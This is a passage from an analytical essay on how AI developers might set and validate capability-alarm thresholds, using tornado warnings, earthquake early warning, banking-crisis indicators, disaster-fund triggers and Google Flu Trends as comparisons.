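| Level | Response | Share of danger level |
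|---|---|---|
| Watch | Test every month instead of every three | 30% |
| Prepare | Build the safeguards | 50% |
| Act | Switch them on | 71% |

Even in the worst case, the protections are still ready in time. Under the single alarm at 35%, they might restrict users for up to three months before the model became dangerous. With three levels, this period is at most one month, because the earlier levels have shortened both *T* and *R*.

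Anthropic adopted something like a "prepare" level in 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous abilities into a checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster work on safeguards. It would not immediately require stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that abilities at that level didn't yet justify them.

Developers may use intermediate levels as an excuse to put off a decision. Waiting makes sense only if the next test is likely to be more informative and the delay does little harm. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) adds the choice of whether to wait to the cost-loss model for users of weather forecasts. A developer that stays at "prepare" should be able to name the result that would make it raise or lower the level.

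### Combining indicators with "any" or "all"

Most developers have several indicators for each danger. They can raise the alarm when any one of them passes its level, or only when all of them do. If each has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their errors are independent, the combinations perform as follows at a base rate of 5%:

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
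|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Any of two | 96% | 19% | 21% |
| Both of two | 64% | 1% | 77% |
| Any of three | 99% | 27% | 16% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 3% | 63% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% | 96% |

Of the two rules for a pair of indicators, "any" is better once the loss is more than about 12 times the cost. "At least two of three" does better than a single indicator in every column, but only because we assume the indicators are independent. If all three tests use the same poor prompts, they will all understate the same model's capabilities, and even the "any" rule will miss it.

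A developer using the "all" rule could avoid an alarm by adding one very demanding test. Under the "any" rule, each new test adds false alarms, which discourages the developer from looking for new signs of danger. It helps to fix the list of indicators in advance and to explain any change.

A staged test is a form of "all" rule, because it raises the alarm only if the model does well at every stage. In 2023, Anthropic allowed its staff to begin with a simple multiple-choice test and to run a thorough one only if the model did well. This saves money, but the first test must miss almost no capable models, because any it misses never take the second.

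Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research mixes the two rules. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The acceleration counts only if the pace has doubled and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Requiring both conditions guards against false alarms from, say, a large purchase of computing power. It could also delay a true alarm while people argue about the cause, although Anthropic limits this risk by requiring only that the cause be plausible.

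### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to choose the danger level, which has been taken as given so far. The developer first sets a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage with an AI system. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability to the harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

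For example, suppose the limit is an added chance of 1 in 10,000 per year of an attack that kills a thousand people, and experts expect one serious attempt every two years (these numbers are invented). The model may then raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 1 in 5,000. If attempts are ten times as common as experts expect, a model at the capability threshold adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the limit.

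The main advantage is that the limit concerns harm itself. Koessler and colleagues argue that developers have mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to catastrophe and neglected how likely that is, which can make capability thresholds too strict. A common unit would also let a company check that its limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons are equally strict. And if the company sets the limit beforehand, it can't decide after seeing an estimate that the risk is acceptable.

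The case against relying on risk estimates is that they are so uncertain. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers. Waiting to see whether an estimate is right is impractical, because it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest reducing this bias by giving each step of the risk model to different assessors, or by having regulators check the result.

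Other industries don't supply an obvious limit to copy. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, cite a survey in which the maximum tolerated frequency of accidents killing at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. They tentatively suggest a limit in that range for Anthropic's fourth safety level as it then stood, and one a hundred times stricter for the third, which would grade the alarm by risk. They thought Anthropic's own limits were probably looser. Its provisional fourth level for misuse would have allowed AI to double the existing risk, which one estimate put at about 1 in 100 per year for a biological catastrophe.

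Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because capability tests are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. That seems right while estimates of harm can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Estimating risk is still useful, because a company that publishes its risk model shows outsiders which assumption its threshold depends on most, and they can challenge it. Koessler and colleagues would also leave a larger margin of safety where the harm is irreversible, and would prefer regulators to set the risk threshold because the public bears the risk.

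## How are storm and earthquake warnings checked?

The US National Weather Service has records of its tornado warnings going back to 1986, and it issues enough warnings for their scores to be informative. Its director, Ken Graham, reported in *From Vision to Value* (2026) that it issued 3,014 in 2025. Damaging earthquakes are much rarer, so researchers test earthquake warnings largely by simulation.

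### Matching warnings with tornadoes

A tornado warning covers a defined area for a set time, typically 30 or 45 minutes. Afterwards, the National Weather Service compares the warning with reports from weather spotters and with damage surveys by its local offices. The surveys officially determine a tornado's strength, length and width, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a page from the service's parent agency, NOAA. Spotters can rarely follow a tornado from beginning to end, so staff estimate its timing from radar.

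The service then scores each tornado minute by minute, as Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*. A minute counts as warned if the tornado was inside the warning area while the warning was in force. The official hit rate is the share of each tornado's minutes that were warned, averaged across tornadoes. The official lead time is the average time from the warning's issue to each minute of the tornado, with unwarned minutes counting as zero. A warning that no tornado follows is a false alarm. The goals are a hit rate of at least 72%, a lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false-alarm ratio of at most 71%.

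In December 2022, a tornado in the Dallas–Fort Worth area stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after it touched down. People at the starting point had no notice, but the official lead time was 2.65 minutes because it is an average over 17 one-minute segments. The first seven segments have a lead time of zero, and the other ten have lead times rising from 0 to 9 minutes. The tornado also counts as 59% of a hit, because ten of the 17 segments had a warning.

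This is defensible because people further along the path did get some notice. However, NOAA's public pages define lead time as the time between the warning and the tornado. Bewley and colleagues found that the official figure was 0.85 minutes, or 12%, higher than it would be under that definition. This implies an official average of about 8 minutes, compared with about 7 under the public definition. The official figure also depends on the weather, because each extra minute a fully warned tornado lasts adds 30 seconds to its lead time.

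### Scores since 1986

In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) counted a hit only if the warning came before the tornado touched down, because they wanted a definition that would work across changes in the official method. Until October 2007, the official hit rate included warnings issued while the tornado was already on the ground. They point out that, under that rule, a system that noticed every tornado only after it had formed could have scored 100%.

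| Year | Warning before the tornado | Warning during it | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1995 | 53% | 7% | 40% |
| 2002 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2013 | 53% | 12% | 35% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

Tornado warnings issued in advance came 18.8 minutes ahead on average between 1986 and 2011, with no clear trend. The official average lead time rose anyway, because it counted misses as zero and forecasters were missing fewer tornadoes. With advance warnings at a constant 18.8 minutes, the rise in the hit rate alone would have raised the official average from about 5 minutes in 1986 to about 13 in 2002. An AI developer that averages its lead times should leave out the misses and report them separately.

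Bewley and colleagues extend the record to fiscal year 2022. The service had not met its goals for hit rate or lead time since 2011, but it had met its false-alarm goal in nine of the last 12 years. NOAA's published hit rates include 57%, 58% and 61% in years when the goal was 72%. Results were better for the most dangerous tornadoes, about 3% of the total. The service has met its lead-time goal for these since 2008, but the overall average doesn't show this because it includes many weak tornadoes.

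### Fewer false alarms, more misses

The hit rate fell abruptly after 2011. Tornadoes devastated several places that spring, including Joplin, Missouri, and the service then faced calls to reduce false alarms. Brooks and Correia concluded that forecasters had started to demand more evidence before issuing a warning, and had not become worse at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones. The service also shortened the usual duration of its warnings from 45 minutes to 30, which further reduced both hits and lead time. From 2012 to 2016, advance warnings came an average of only 15.6 minutes before the tornado.

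To separate skill from the alarm level, Brooks and Correia plotted each year on an ROC diagram. The later years lay on roughly the same curve as those just before 2012, but further down it, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms. A loss of skill would have moved them to a worse curve. Changes in tornado strength explained less than a tenth of the fall in the hit rate. Warnings of severe thunderstorms, which had not faced the same pressure, showed little or no change.

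The one weakness of Brooks and Correia's method is that an ROC curve requires a count of the storms for which forecasters correctly decided not to issue a warning, and nobody records all of them. They assumed that tornadoes made up a tenth of the cases forecasters considered. They say this assumption affects the numbers but not the conclusion.

Brooks and Correia estimate that, near a false-alarm ratio of 75%, each percentage point taken off the ratio lowers the hit rate by about two points. If there are 100 tornadoes and the service warns of 65 of them with a false-alarm ratio of 75%, it issues 260 warnings, assuming one warning per hit. Cutting the ratio to 70% reduces the hits to 55 and the warnings to about 183, so the service issues 77 fewer warnings and misses ten more tornadoes. Under the cost-loss rule, this is worthwhile only if the avoidable loss from a miss is less than about eight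 times the cost of a warning. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated these costs.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Roulston and Smith's case for a higher alarm level depends on people responding less to warnings that are often wrong. Researchers had found little evidence of this when the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter tested it in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They found more tornado casualties in parts of the United States where the recent false-alarm ratio had been higher. Simmons later told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that reducing false alarms had merit even at the risk of missing some storms.

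In a later survey of residents of the south-eastern United States, however, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that the actual false-alarm ratio in people's counties did not predict whether they took protective action. Residents' estimates of the ratio did not correlate with the actual one either, which makes it harder to see how the ratio could have discouraged them from acting.

Casualty figures measure harm directly, but they don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The figures also depend on few events: fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, according to NOAA's reply to Bewley and colleagues, and half of those kill one person. Surveys ask about behaviour directly, but people may overstate how often they take shelter. Bewley and colleagues found that the weather service has no data on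 how the public responds to its warnings. It is plausible that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, but the evidence is too weak to show that this effect justified giving up ten or more points of hit rate.

An AI developer can more easily find out how people respond to its alarms, because most of those who must respond are its own staff. It can record what they did after each alarm.

### Accuracy against time in earthquake warnings

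Earthquake early warning detects an earthquake that has already started. Sensors pick up the first waves, which travel fastest, and software uses them to estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude. It then calculates how strong the shaking will be at each distance and alerts places where this exceeds an alarm level, if possible before the stronger waves arrive. ShakeAlert, the American system, works this way, as does most of Japan's system. Nobody has time to check an alert before it goes out, so a technical fault can trigger an alert when there is no earthquake.

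In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) asked how accurate an earthquake warning system could be at best. They simulated 10 million earthquakes and assumed that the system instantly received the exact size and location of each one. The only remaining error came from variation in the shaking, which at a given spot typically differs from the expected value by a factor of about two. The table shows the results for a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20% of the acceleration due to gravity. The last two columns give the share of preventable losses that the user avoids, after subtracting the cost of all precautions taken, when damage costs 100 times or five times as much as a precaution.

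| Alarm level (expected shaking) | Hit rate | False-alarm ratio | Saving if damage costs 100 times as much | Saving if damage costs 5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 8.2% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 6.4% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

The savings follow from a formula equivalent to the one in the study:

saving = hit rate × [1 − *C*/(*L* × precision)]

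An alarm set to sound when the expected shaking reaches the damaging level misses 72% of damaging earthquakes, even with perfect knowledge of the source. This happens because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. An increase of one in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer but only doubles the shaking. So there are always many earthquakes whose expected shaking is just below the alarm level, and some of them shake harder than expected. Any noisy indicator will miss dangerous cases in the same way if many cases lie just below the danger level.

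A low alarm level therefore suits people who only have to get under a desk. But an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, and Minson and colleagues doubt that such warnings would suit nuclear plants at all. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* (2019) reports that people who want an excellent chance of being warned about an earthquake that comes twice a decade will probably get four false warnings in the same ten years.

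Real systems also have to wait for data, because a large earthquake takes time to grow and the software can't be sure in the first seconds how large it will become. Waiting improves the estimate but shortens the warning, especially for people near the source. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) found in *The limits of earthquake early warning* that users with lower alarm levels get longer warnings on average, because weak shaking is enough to trigger an alert before the earthquake has fully developed.

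*Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed recordings of the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through warning software. EPIC, an algorithm that ShakeAlert uses, could have issued an alert for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in four seconds. Its initial magnitude estimate was only about 7, because it uses just four seconds of data from the first waves. A method that uses a longer stretch of data estimated 7.5. EPIC's underestimate did little harm when the alarm level was set low, and some places that later shook strongly would have had 20 to 30 seconds' warning. The same error could have left people without an alert if the level had been set high.

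### What makes these checks possible

The weather service can measure its performance because tornadoes are common, with about 1,400 recorded a year between 2008 and 2022. If tornadoes struck independently, a 60% hit rate measured over one year would have a margin of error of less than three percentage points. They come in outbreaks, so the real uncertainty is larger, but still far smaller than for the ten outcomes in the earlier example. AI developers have only isolated cases, such as OpenAI's warning about Astra.

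A tornado also leaves evidence that doesn't depend on the warning, but the local offices that issue warnings also survey the damage, and they may look harder where they expected a tornado. Other people can see the damage too, however, and outsiders have repeatedly checked the scoring. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (1998) judged the service's statistics mostly valid. Bewley and colleagues recalculated the scores from the underlying records, which is how they measured the effect of the mislabelled lead time. In Canada, a group at Western University publishes its own scores in *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment*.

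With Astra, by contrast, OpenAI issued the warning, organised the tests and announced the finding that confirmed it. Outside testers could make such findings more independent if they had enough access and did not know whether there had been a warning.

Developers could start publishing a record of their indicators' alarms and misses now. For each alarm, it would give the date, the indicator's reading, and what later, more thorough tests found. It would also list any model that turned out to be over a capability threshold without setting off an alarm. Each record would be short for years, but outsiders could combine the records of several companies if the companies used the same definitions.

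Such a score would still measure alarms against abilities rather than harm. The weather service's scoring has a similar limit, because it measures warnings against tornadoes rather than lives saved. Bewley and colleagues recommended measures of deaths and economic losses. NOAA agreed only in part, because deaths vary greatly from year to year and a warning can't stop a tornado from destroying a house. It agreed to run an internal test of a measure based on deaths.

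## How are warnings of banking crises and other rare disasters tested?

Warnings of banking crises can't be scored every year, as the weather service scores tornado warnings, because most countries have two or fewer crises in their usable records. Economists have still tested one indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap, thoroughly enough for regulators to write it into international rules. The gap shows whether households and businesses have borrowed unusually heavily for the size of their economy.

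### From credit gap to capital buffer

Basel III, a set of banking rules that regulators from the main economies agreed on in 2010, lets a country make its banks hold extra capital during a credit boom. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. This buffer can be up to 2.5% of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. When a crisis comes, regulators release the buffer so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

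The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation:

ratio = (private credit / GDP) × 100

gap = ratio − long-term trend of the ratio

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8, for gaps between 2 and 10

Below a gap of 2 percentage points the buffer is zero, and above 10 it stays at 2.5%. The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which looks for the line that minimises

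Σ(ratio − trend)² + λ × Σ(change in the trend's slope)²

The first term keeps the line close to the data, and the second keeps it smooth, with a larger λ making it smoother. Economists usually set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data on business cycles, but the Committee chose 400,000 because credit cycles last about four times as long. To keep the hindcast fair, it calculates each quarter's trend using only data up to that quarter.

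The Committee's British figures show how the rule would have worked before the crisis of 2007:

| Quarter | Ratio | Trend | Gap | Buffer under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, second | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005, third | 130.5 | 126.1 | 4.4 | 0.75% |
| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007, third (crisis begins) | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
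| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The gap passed 2 three years before the crisis, but banks get up to a year's notice of an increase, so the full buffer would have come into force just as the crisis began, or slightly later given delays in publishing the data. The gap then kept rising until early 2009, partly because GDP was falling. A regulator who waited for it to drop would have released the buffer far too late, so the Committee suggests watching other signs, such as market indicators of stress. An AI developer may likewise need one indicator for switching safeguards on and another for switching them off.

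### The noise-to-signal ratio

The standard way of comparing such indicators comes from the economists Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart. A reading above a threshold counts as a signal, and the signal is correct if a crisis follows within a fixed period. They then calculate:

noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate / hit rate

A useless indicator scores 100%, and the alarm in the earlier invented example scores 12.5% (10%/80%).

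One comparison covered 49 crises in 36 countries and counted a signal as correct if a crisis followed within three years. Among the indicators that signalled at least two thirds of the crises, the credit gap had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. At a threshold of 10 points, it signalled 67% of the crises and had a ratio of 16%. The ratio was 30% for property price growth, 33% for credit growth and 60% for GDP growth.

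Even with a ratio of 16%, about half of the signals would be false alarms, because crises were rare. They came about once every 20 to 25 years in these countries, so roughly one reading in seven or eight fell in the three years before a crisis.

The requirement to signal two thirds of crises matters because an indicator can get a good ratio by rarely signaling. One with a hit rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would have a ratio of 10%, better than the credit gap's, but would miss nine crises in ten.

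The indicator shows that a country has become vulnerable to a crisis, but something else sets the crisis off, and the method does not predict when. Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart (2000) write in *Early Warning System* that predicting the timing is "likely to remain an elusive task".

### What pooling the crises shows

With so few crises in each country, economists combine those of many countries and treat them as examples of the same process. The Basel Committee lists the gap before 24 crises, divided into three groups:

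| Type of crisis | Number | Average gap above 2 in the third year before | Average gap above 2 in the last year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Other crises with domestic causes | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Caused by exposure to other countries | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 24 | 18 | 19 |

The Committee chose the levels of 2 and 10 by looking at these same crises. It wanted a lower level that the gap would cross two to three years before a major crisis, and an upper level that the gap would reach before the crisis began. The table's result of nine out of nine therefore shows only that the rule can fit past crises.

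The nine crises are also not nine separate pieces of evidence, because four belong to the global crisis of 2007–08 and three to the Nordic crisis of 1990–91. The other two are Japan and Mexico. A perfect record would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 28% if all nine were independent, but at 53% if they amount to four episodes.

The missed crises were mostly in countries whose banks lost money abroad. In the year before the 2007 crisis, Germany's gap averaged −11, so the rule would have required no extra capital for lending at home. Basel III partly makes up for this by basing each bank's buffer on where its borrowers are. A German bank with many American loans would have had to hold more capital because the American gap averaged about 12.

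False alarms are harder to count. Australia's gap averaged 17 in 2007, enough for the maximum buffer, and no banking crisis followed. Spain's averaged 42 that year. The Committee's 2010 list has no Spanish crisis after 1993, so Spain looks like a false alarm too. But in 2012 Spain needed a European loan to rescue its banks. Its 2007 reading therefore counts as a false alarm if a crisis must follow within three years, but not if the limit is five.

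### Timing, stability and accuracy

*Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2014) describes what regulators need from an indicator besides accuracy. The signal must come early enough for the response to take effect, but not so early that political support for the response has faded by the time of the crisis. The indicator should be stable, because regulators tend to watch a trend for some time before acting, and one that keeps changing direction gives them reason to wait. Regulators also have to understand the indicator, or they will probably ignore it.

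*Improving EWIs for banking crises*, a 2012 draft, gives results for 25 crises in 27 countries. When a signal counted as correct if a crisis came at any time in the next five years, the area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for the credit gap, 0.91 for the debt service ratio (the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments), 0.80 for the gap between property prices and their trend, and 0.75 for GDP growth.

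Testing each quarter before the crisis separately gave different results. The credit gap's area under the curve fell to around 0.8 but stayed near that level, ranging from 0.75 in the fifth year before a crisis to 0.84 in the second. The debt service ratio scored close to 0.9 in the last quarter before a crisis and lower in earlier quarters. Property prices usually peaked about two years before the crisis and then fell, so a regulator following them would have relaxed too soon. GDP growth gave almost no information in any single quarter, and its earlier score of 0.75 had come from the wide window. An AI developer that reports one figure for "danger within two years" could be misled in the same way.

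Drehmann and Juselius concluded that the credit gap is the better indicator at longer horizons and the debt service ratio at shorter ones. Banks need about a year to raise capital, so the credit gap is better suited to setting the countercyclical capital buffer. The study compared indicators by the area under the ROC curve, which covers all possible thresholds, because nobody knows the costs of a crisis or of regulation well enough to choose one. The test therefore supports the credit gap as an indicator but provides little evidence on whether 2 and 10 percentage points are the right thresholds.

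### Objections to the gap

The best-known objection is that readings can change afterwards. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* that later revisions to the US gap, the difference between the credit-to-GDP ratio and its trend, were as large as the gap itself. Corrected statistics caused only a small part of the revisions. Most came from the trend, because the estimate for a given quarter can shift a long way once data for later years are available. The filter used to estimate the trend is least reliable at the end of a series, which is where regulators always have to use it.

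Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, replied that the revised gap, calculated with later data, is not the right standard. At the horizons that matter for policy, the gap known at the time predicted crises much better than the revised gap, which did better only in the last year before a crisis. This is a good answer if the gap only has to warn, but a weaker one if it also sets the size of the buffer, which rises as the gap widens from 2 to 10 percentage points.

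A long boom also pulls the trend upward, so the gap can shrink while debt stays high. The Dutch gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008. Changes in how statisticians compile the data can distort the trend too. Japan's credit series jumped by about 10 points in 1998 for this reason, and Drehmann and Tsatsaronis calculate that such a jump takes more than 20 years to disappear from the gap. They advise adjusting for breaks and using the gap only with at least ten years of data. AI developers create similar breaks whenever they change a test or the tools a model may use while taking it.

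Several economists doubt that the filter is worth using. *Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) showed that the gap is nearly equivalent to the simple change in the credit ratio over 16 quarters. *Measuring the Credit Gap* (Hamilton and Leff, 2020) found that growth in the ratio over five years predicts crises more reliably. Kauko and Tölö (2019) used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the best λ is much lower than 400,000. These criticisms don't undermine the main finding, since every version measures unusually fast growth in debt. A better filter also seems to make little practical difference, with about one fewer wrong call in ten years.

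The choice of crises probably matters more. Economists disagree about which episodes count and when they began. In their draft, Drehmann and Juselius left out crises caused purely by losses on foreign loans. This is reasonable for an indicator of domestic credit, but it removes the kind of crisis that the gap most often misses. Their results apply to home-grown crises, so a regulator who wants to know the chance of *any* crisis should expect more misses.

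Drehmann and Tsatsaronis tested the gap on a larger group of 53 countries and found that it performed worse in emerging economies, where it was barely better than chance more than three years before a crisis. They attribute this to the small number of crises, ten at most, but rapid borrowing may also reflect healthy growth more often in developing economies.

### A guide joined to judgement

Regulators have responded by keeping the gap without binding themselves to it. The Basel Committee requires them to calculate and publish it, but lets them set a different buffer from the one it implies if they explain why. European law calls this "guided discretion" (Kalatie, Laakkonen and Tölö, 2015). The Bank of England adopted 18 indicators, including the gap. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) found that household debt and cross-border debt are also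 useful indicators, and that combining indicators improves the results.

Regulators can use judgement to correct a false alarm, such as a credit-to-GDP gap that rises only because GDP has fallen. They can also use it as an excuse for doing nothing during a popular boom. Publishing the guide makes this easier to detect, because outsiders can see what it recommended and assess the reasons for departing from it. A published guide that allows for judgement is a useful middle course between a score that triggers safeguards automatically and Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company argues its case with no indicator reading fixed in advance.

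Many countries released their buffers when covid struck in 2020, the first widespread use of buffers in a downturn. No credit indicator could have predicted a pandemic. Partly for this reason, several regulators now require some buffer even in ordinary times. The equivalent for AI would be to keep basic safeguards on permanently and use the alarm only to decide when to add more.

### Triggers that release money

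Some disaster funds pay out automatically when an indicator reaches an agreed level. The World Bank launched one, the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, in 2017 after money arrived slowly during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Investors bought high-interest bonds, and some or all of their money would go to poor countries if an outbreak met preset conditions.

To trigger a payout, a coronavirus outbreak had to last at least 12 weeks, cause enough deaths, spread across borders and still be growing in poorer countries. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the 12 weeks did not end until late March. On 17 April, the firm that calculated the trigger confirmed that the outbreak had met every condition by 31 March. Covid had killed more than 130,000 people by the time this confirmation released about $196 million for 64 countries.

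The facility's bonds had already failed to pay out for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020, because the conditions required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Only a separate cash fund within the facility provided money.

The conditions were objective and hard to manipulate, which investors wanted, and they made a false alarm very unlikely. But deaths and cross-border spread are lagging indicators, and because all the conditions had to be met, the slowest one determined the payout date. A hindcast on past epidemics could have revealed this delay if the designers had checked when the money would have arrived as well as whether it would have been paid.

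Humanitarian agencies now try to pay out aid before a disaster strikes. In July 2020, a United Nations emergency fund released $5.2 million ahead of floods in Bangladesh. Its trigger was a graded alarm of the kind described earlier, with two stages. A forecast about ten days ahead started preparations, and a more reliable one about five days ahead released the aid.

To test a trigger of this kind, the agency runs the current forecasting model on past weather, lists the dates on which it would have paid, and compares them with records of floods or droughts. If it would have paid and no disaster followed, that counts as "acting in vain". In an invented example, a river had four serious floods in 20 years, and the trigger would have been met five times, three of them before a flood. The hit rate is 75% (three of the four floods), and the agency would have acted in vain two times out of five.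 Before anyone agrees to the trigger, staff can tell donors and local governments to expect a payment about once every four years, and to expect no flood after two payments in five.

Agencies also limit losses from false alarms through the actions they choose. Cash helps a poor family even if the river doesn't flood, whereas an unnecessary evacuation mostly causes loss. Droughts develop over months, so an agency can stop partway if later forecasts improve.

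These hindcasts cover few events. Records of past damage are also often poor, so agencies may have to test a trigger against river levels instead of damage. A flood that would have destroyed a village 20 years ago may also do little damage now if the village has a new embankment.

### Can AI developers pool their cases?

AI developers have even fewer cases than banking regulators. They could get more by combining results across models and companies, but whether this would work depends on what they want to predict.

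Economists can pool data on banking crises across countries because every country has figures for credit and GDP, and because economists broadly agree on what a banking crisis is. AI has no comparable set of real-world catastrophes. Developers could, however, pool evidence on the narrower question of whether a quick test predicts what experts later find in a thorough one. OpenAI's assessment of Astra would be one case. Other companies could add theirs if they ran the same test, gave models similar tools and defined the capability threshold in the same way. Their thresholds and methods currently differ, so a score of 60 at one company may not mean the same as a 60 at another.

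Another difficulty is that test cases may not be independent. Suppose that five developers each contribute four models that experts have found to be over a threshold, and that the indicator gave a warning in time for all 20. If the cases are independent, the upper bound on the miss rate is 14%. If the correlation within each company is 0.5, as in the earlier example, the 20 cases are equivalent to only eight independent ones, and the bound rises to 31%. Errors shared between companies would raise it further. Banking data have a similar problem, because the crisis of 2007–08 struck many countries at once.

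The most useful check would be to choose the alarm level using data from all the developers but one, then test it on the one left out. Repeating this for each developer would show whether a rule learned at some companies works at others. The credit gap, for example, predicted banking crises less well in emerging economies. The pool would also need to include models that never crossed the threshold. A result from only the largest companies might not hold for a small developer with different training methods and fewer testers.

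## What if an indicator tracks the trend but not the total?

Some capability thresholds depend on an amount, such as Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. An indicator that rises whenever progress speeds up may not show whether the pace has grown by 20% or by 200%. Public-health agencies have the same problem in epidemics, because they often have an early sign of whether infections are rising or falling but no count of the people infected.

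### Four claims an indicator can support

Suppose a developer tests its models on hacking tasks to judge how much they would help attackers. It might use the scores to support four different claims:

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Rank | One company's model would help attackers more than another company's |
| Direction | The company's models are becoming more helpful to attackers |
| Size of change | The new model gives attackers twice as much help as the last one |
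| Level | With the new model, an amateur's attack succeeds 20% of the time |

An indicator that supports one claim may not support another. The County of San Diego publishes virus readings from three sewage plants, but tells readers to assess trends only within a single plant because the plants serve populations of very different sizes. Readers therefore can't use the data to rank the plants.

Software that estimates patients' risks can rank the patients well and still get the level of risk wrong. *Calibration* warns that such software may overestimate every patient's risk, and that researchers check for this far less often than they check the ranking. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores for heart surgery, explains that when the level is right, about 10% of patients with a predicted 10% risk of death die. Doctors can use the ranking alone to decide which patients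 to see first, but they need the level to decide whether an operation is worth its risk.

The area under the ROC curve depends only on how the indicator ranks cases. Correlation is not much better, because it measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and multiplying every reading in one set by ten leaves it unchanged. Bland and Altman, in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, call correlation misleading for deciding whether a new measuring technique can replace an old one.

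### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google began estimating the amount of flu in the United States from people's searches. The official US figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), measure the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness and arrive one to two weeks late. Google picked the 45 searches, out of the 50 million most common, that had correlated best with the CDC's figures between 2003 and 2007, and scaled them to estimate the same percentage.

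*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten seasons of estimates with official records. The table shows four of the comparisons. R² is the square of the correlation, and the excess is the flu-like illness above the normal seasonal baseline, added up over the outbreak.

| Outbreak | R² | Official peak | Google's peak | Google's excess as share of official excess |
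|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, spring 2009 | 0.91 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% |
| United States, autumn 2009 | 0.98 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74% |
| United States, 2012–13 | 0.90 | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% |
| New York City, 2012–13 | 0.94 | 5.9% | 12.7% | 296% |

(The R² for autumn 2009 covers the whole 2009–10 season.)

Google's estimates almost completely missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. They still had an R² of 0.91 for that wave because they rose and fell at the right times, though only slightly. Google rebuilt the model that autumn using data from the pandemic. Three years later, the new model estimated the winter's excess at more than two and a half times its real size, again with an R² of about 0.9.

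These errors in size would also have led a health department relying on Google's estimates to act too early in one outbreak and not at all in another. Olson and colleagues counted an epidemic as starting when readings stayed above a threshold for consecutive weeks. In 2012–13, Google's estimate passed its threshold eight weeks before the official figure passed its own. In spring 2009, Google's estimate never stayed above its threshold long enough to count as an epidemic.

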